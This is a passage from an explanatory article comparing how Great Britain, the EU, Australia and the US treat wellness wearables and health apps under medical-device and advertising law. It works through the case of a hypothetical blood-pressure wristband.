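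The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes a similar view of wellness to the EU's. Under its guidance, software that monitors general fitness, health or well-being is unlikely to be a medical device. The MHRA also warns that a "not a medical device" disclaimer does not help a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The FDA took the same position on WHOOP's disclaimers.

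The EU and Great Britain differ more in how they classify medical devices than in how they define them. Great Britain's 2002 regulations have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11, so some apps that need an outside assessment in the EU can stay in class I in Great Britain. A wristband intended for monitoring blood pressure as a vital sign would probably still be in class IIa under the older British rules for active devices.

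The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body, regulates UK advertising. Its code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims, and medical claims may need trials in people. In 2018, the ASA ruled against a Facebook advertisement that called Natural Cycles "highly accurate" contraception. The app already had European certification as a contraceptive, but the ASA found that the evidence did not justify such a strong claim.

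The ASA cannot fine advertisers, and mostly relies on getting advertisements withdrawn or changed. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Australia

Australia has the clearest written rule. Since February 2021, its Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has excluded some consumer health software from medical-device regulation altogether. The wellness exclusion covers software that measures or monitors a physical parameter, and its examples include movement, sleep, heart rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. It has four main conditions:

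- The maker intends the software for consumers, to promote general health or wellness.
- The measurement is non-invasive.
- The software is not for use in clinical practice.
- It is not for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring, predicting or treating a serious disease.

Broadly, a disease is serious if people should not diagnose or treat it without a health professional. Hypertension would very probably count, so a company can offer blood pressure as a wellness measurement but cannot offer to find or manage high blood pressure.

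The exclusion does not require a product to be accurate. A wristband that only ever repeated its calibration reading could meet all four conditions. The exclusion may not cover hormone scores, because testosterone is a chemical in the blood and not obviously a "physical parameter" like movement or temperature. If it does not, the developer would have to argue that the app was never a medical device.

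Australian consumer law still prohibits misleading claims about excluded products. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can issue a notice requiring a company to produce any evidence it has for a claim, much as the FTC did with the maker of Calmara.

### One wristband in four jurisdictions

Suppose a company sells a wristband that shows a blood pressure reading, such as 128/82, each morning. The company advertises the reading as a way to see how sleep and exercise affect the body, never mentions hypertension, and uses no colours to mark readings as healthy or unhealthy. The answers for Europe and Britain are based on an analysis of the rules above, not on decisions by a regulator.

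| | Position under device law | Accuracy evidence that device law requires | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Validation, with no set error limit | How good the validation must be |
| European Union | Probably not a device | None | Whether a blood pressure number implies a medical purpose |
| Great Britain | Probably not a device | None | The same, with less recent case law |
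| Australia | Excluded from regulation | None | When a wellness claim becomes a claim about hypertension |

The FDA's new policy seems lenient compared with its 2025 warning to WHOOP. However, it is the only one of the four policies that calls for any validation of this wristband, although nobody has to check the results before sale.

An alert that the wearer may have hypertension would make the wristband a medical device in all four places, as would an advertisement aimed at people who want to manage the condition.

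The disagreement is about showing a reading without interpreting it. Brain Products is the company's best argument in Europe, because the court accepted that even heart recordings can have a non-medical purpose. But BioSemi's customers were scientists, who had an obvious use for the signals unrelated to anyone's health. A man who sees a blood pressure of 150/95 on his wrist has few uses for it except to check for hypertension or worry about it. A regulator could argue that he would reasonably understand the product as medical, and the 2026 ruling gives some support for considering the user's perspective.

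In the EU and Great Britain, a company generally decides for itself whether its product is a medical device, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator has approved of a wristband or never looked at it. The availability of WHOOP's feature in more than 50 countries is therefore weak evidence that it was lawful in all of them.
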